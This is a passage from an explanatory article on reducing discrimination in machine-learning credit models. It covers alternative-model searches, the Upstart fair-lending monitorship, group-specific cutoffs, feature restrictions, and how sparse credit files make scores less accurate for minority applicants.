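A search like this can undo the effect of bad labels without anyone having to find those labels. In the earlier store card example, the false defaults taught the model to reject cardholders, most of whom were women. A search would try dropping the card, and everyone would then be approved.

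The lender might still turn that model down, because dropping the card lowers the AUC on the lender's faulty records from 0.60 to 0.50. On true outcomes, the AUC is 0.50 with or without the card, because the card is unrelated to repayment.

Most lenders search much less thoroughly than this. For *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), Black, Bogen and colleagues interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside specialists. Most of those who described a search said their firms remove one feature at a time and retrain the model. This can fail when other features carry the same information, as it did when Hurlin and colleagues removed features from their decision tree. A few firms train thousands of models and choose the fairest of those that perform within 1% or 2% of the original.

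Many lenders also keep model builders away from data on race and sex, for fear of disparate treatment. One engineer said that after a bad result, the builders were told to change the model but couldn't see the analysis, so they didn't know what to change. Another firm gave its builders a tool that estimates bias without revealing anyone's race, but limited how often they could run it, because someone who ran it 150 times could in effect work out the hidden information.

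### How much accuracy must a lender give up?

The most detailed public account of such a search concerns Upstart, an online platform whose software approves and prices consumer loans based partly on applicants' education. In 2020 the NAACP Legal Defense Fund and the Student Borrower Protection Center raised concerns that using education this way could hurt borrowers of color. Upstart and the two groups agreed to appoint the law firm Relman Colfax as independent monitor.

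Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022) reports no evidence that individual features were acting as stand-ins for race, but Black applicants' adverse impact ratio was below 0.90, the threshold for requiring a search for an alternative model. The monitoring team tried many combinations of features and settings. An alternative could not create a significant new gap for another group or predict another group's risk meaningfully less well. The team found a model that would probably have met these conditions and would have reduced the gap for Black applicants, but Upstart updated its own model before the team finished the analysis.

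Upstart and the monitor never agreed on how much worse an alternative model could perform. Upstart compares two models on the same portions of its data and tests whether one is reliably more accurate. The monitor estimated how much the existing model's average error would vary from one set of data to another, and accepted any alternative whose average error fell within that range.

Suppose the existing model's error is 480, 490, 500, 510 and 520 points on five portions of the data, and an alternative's error is 5 points higher on each. Upstart's test would show that the alternative is clearly less accurate. The monitor would accept the alternative, because its average error of 505 is within one standard error (about 7 points) of the existing model's average of 500.

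Upstart's test is better for finding out whether accuracy has fallen, because it uses the same easy and hard cases for both models. But it doesn't show whether a difference of 5 points matters. The monitor's test is meant to show that, but does so imperfectly, because its range was 10 points either way with five portions of data and would have been about 5 with 15, even though a given error costs Upstart's business the same in both cases.

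The monitor had better evidence from a test on later loans. It trained an ordinary model and a less discriminatory one on loans made before December 2018. On held-out loans from the same period, the less discriminatory model's error was 8.9 points worse. On loans from early 2019, its error was only 0.4 points worse, and it did better than the ordinary model on two of the five portions. This suggests that a small advantage in development can disappear once conditions change. However, the test used a simplified version of Upstart's model. The team had also used data that included the later loans to decide which features to drop, so the test may overstate how well the less discriminatory model performs.

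Upstart argued that, unlike a bank, it cannot absorb a small loss of accuracy because it depends on money from lenders and investors, who are very sensitive to how well it predicts risk. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), the final report, conceded that a court might side with Upstart but warned that a lender that insists on equal accuracy will rarely if ever adopt an alternative. The existing model was built to score as high as possible on the lender's chosen measure, so nearly any other model will score a little lower.

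This also explains why the monitor found trade-offs common even though legal scholars say that alternatives nearly always exist. There may be many models almost as accurate as the best one but very few that match it exactly.

The law doesn't specify how closely an alternative model must match the existing model's performance. The test in the old commentary on Regulation B was whether an alternative could "reasonably" meet the lender's need just as well, while some courts have required it to be "equally effective". *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025) lists three rules of thumb that lenders use: the alternative is within one or two percentage points of the existing model, it falls within the existing model's margin of error, or it is more accurate than a model the lender used before.

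Another standard is the drop in performance that a lender already tolerates. Some lenders let a model's performance drop by 5% before they rebuild it, and Relman Colfax suggests that such a lender could not plausibly call the same drop unacceptable when it would narrow a racial gap. One specialist made the same point to Black and colleagues. Another described modelers who insisted that "a .000001 change in the AUC is meaningfully different". This standard seems the fairest of the three or four on offer, since the lender chose its tolerance when fairness was not at stake.

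Upstart adopted most of the monitor's other recommendations, including the 0.90 threshold for starting a search. It also developed a new search method based on adversarial debiasing, but planned to use it only when the ratio fell below 0.80 or the model overestimated a protected group's risk. Upstart said its approach could substantially reduce gaps, but the monitor did not check this claim.

Since both reports came out, the CFPB has removed disparate impact from Regulation B, which gives federal examiners less reason to ask about alternatives. This could matter more than any technical dispute, because the people Black and colleagues interviewed said that examinations drove their work much more than lawsuits did. One lawyer said that without the legal risk, "we wouldn't even do this review".

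### Separate cutoffs and other uses of group membership

A lender could also keep its model and lower the cutoff for one group. In the women's example, a cutoff of 70% for women and 80% for men would get all the women approved. If the lender had checked its files and knew that 90% of women actually repaid, the lower cutoff would offset a known error in the scores. Kozodoi, Jacob and Lessmann's method of reversing decisions near the cutoff works similarly, approving borderline applicants from one group and rejecting those from the other.

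In the United States, separate cutoffs would still be disparate treatment even if the lender had a good reason for them, so the lender would do better to correct the records and retrain the model.

The main exception is the special purpose credit program. During the monitorship, Upstart proposed one that would have offered lower rates to disadvantaged applicants identified by census tract. The monitor and the two nonprofits declined to endorse it but took no view on its merits. The 2026 changes to Regulation B have since greatly restricted for-profit lenders' use of these programs.

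Reweighing and adversarial debiasing are harder to classify because they use people's group membership during training but not when the lender decides on an application. A lawyer told Black and colleagues that people in the industry don't think they can factor demographics directly into building a model, even to reduce discrimination. Another participant said regulators had not fully approved many of these methods. Upstart nevertheless reported using adversarial debiasing, so lenders don't all read the law the same way. Searching over features and settings looks safer because the lender uses group membership only to compare finished models.

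### Limiting what the model can see

Biased labels do the most harm when a model can infer which group an applicant belongs to. A lender can make this harder by allowing only features clearly connected to repayment. According to Black and colleagues, some lenders already sort features into red, yellow and green lists, banning the red ones and requiring further analysis of the yellow ones.

The best recent test of this idea is about university admissions, not credit. Isley and colleagues deliberately raised men's admissions scores and lowered women's, by as much as 2.5 points on average. They then compared models trained on a language model's general numerical summary of each application's text with models trained on 396 criteria that admissions staff considered relevant, such as past coursework and work experience.

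The text summaries revealed applicants' gender almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.996. Removing names, pronouns and other obvious clues only lowered the AUC to 0.813, while the criteria had an AUC of 0.617. When the bias in the scores was greatest, the model trained on text summaries put almost no women in its top fifth. The model trained on the criteria showed almost no bias when the researchers changed an application's apparent gender, and the group of students it chose was the most balanced and had the highest original scores.

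Relevant features can still carry bias. If women do more public service and the labels undervalue women, the model may learn to undervalue public service. Isley and colleagues tested a similar case by raising the scores of economics, business and engineering majors, most of whom were men. The admission criteria included major, so the quality of the admitted class fell as the bonus grew.

Lenders may face this problem more often than admissions offices. A record of late payments is so relevant to credit that any list of approved features would include it, even if the lender had wrongly recorded women's deferred payments as missed.

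### When the credit file is the problem

All of these methods try to get better or fairer decisions from the information a lender already has, but that information is sometimes insufficient. Suppose that in each of two groups, half the applicants have a 95% chance of repaying and half have a 65% chance. Credit files place 95% of the first group in the correct half, but only 70% of the second group.

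| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Repayment among applicants who look safe | 93.5% | 86% |
| Repayment among applicants who look risky | 66.5% | 74% |
| Approved with a 90% cutoff | Half | None |
| Approved with a 70% cutoff | Half | All |

The groups are equally creditworthy and every label is right, but a lender with a 90% cutoff rejects everyone in the second group. With a lower cutoff, the same uncertainty leads the lender to approve too many people in that group.

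Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, looked for this problem in the credit reports of 50 million Americans. To judge the accuracy of scores for people whom mortgage lenders had rejected, they checked whether those people repaid other debts, such as car loans. VantageScore 3.0, a widely used credit score, had an AUC 7% to 9% lower for minority and low-income mortgage applicants than for others. Using a separate model of the mortgage market, they estimated that the standard deviation of the random error in scores was 2.2 times as large for minority applicants as for other applicants.

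They then tried to fix the scoring models. Training a separate model for each group barely reduced the difference in accuracy, and neither did giving disadvantaged groups more weight in training. This was true of both logistic regression and more advanced methods with hundreds of features. (The weights here were meant to improve accuracy, not to equalize good labels as reweighing does.)

Differences in the credit files explained about half the gap in accuracy. Minority and low-income applicants had fewer loans, shorter histories, less varied accounts and more past defaults. Stanford HAI's *How Flawed Data Aggravates Inequality in Credit* (2021) explains that a single missed payment years ago can weigh heavily on a file with little else in it. Most of the remaining gap was among people with no record of default, and some of it seemed to reflect defaults that were inherently harder to predict.

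Blattner and Nelson estimate that if scores were equally precise for everyone, the disparity in approval rates would shrink by up to half. For minority applicants, nearly half of the additional approvals would come from no longer rejecting people to whom it made economic sense to lend. These figures are rough because they come from a simulation that assumes bell-shaped distributions of risk and error and leaves out interest rates. They also assume perfect equality of information, which no one has shown how to achieve. If some defaults are inherently harder to predict, longer credit files alone would not be enough.

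Still, half the disparity is a lot, and cleaning labels could not remove it if the records are accurate but sparse. A lender can look for more evidence, such as rent payments, or lend to some people with low scores and see who repays, which Blattner suggests. Each loan would also give the borrower a longer credit history. Rejected applicants don't get that chance, so the next lender has just as little information about them.
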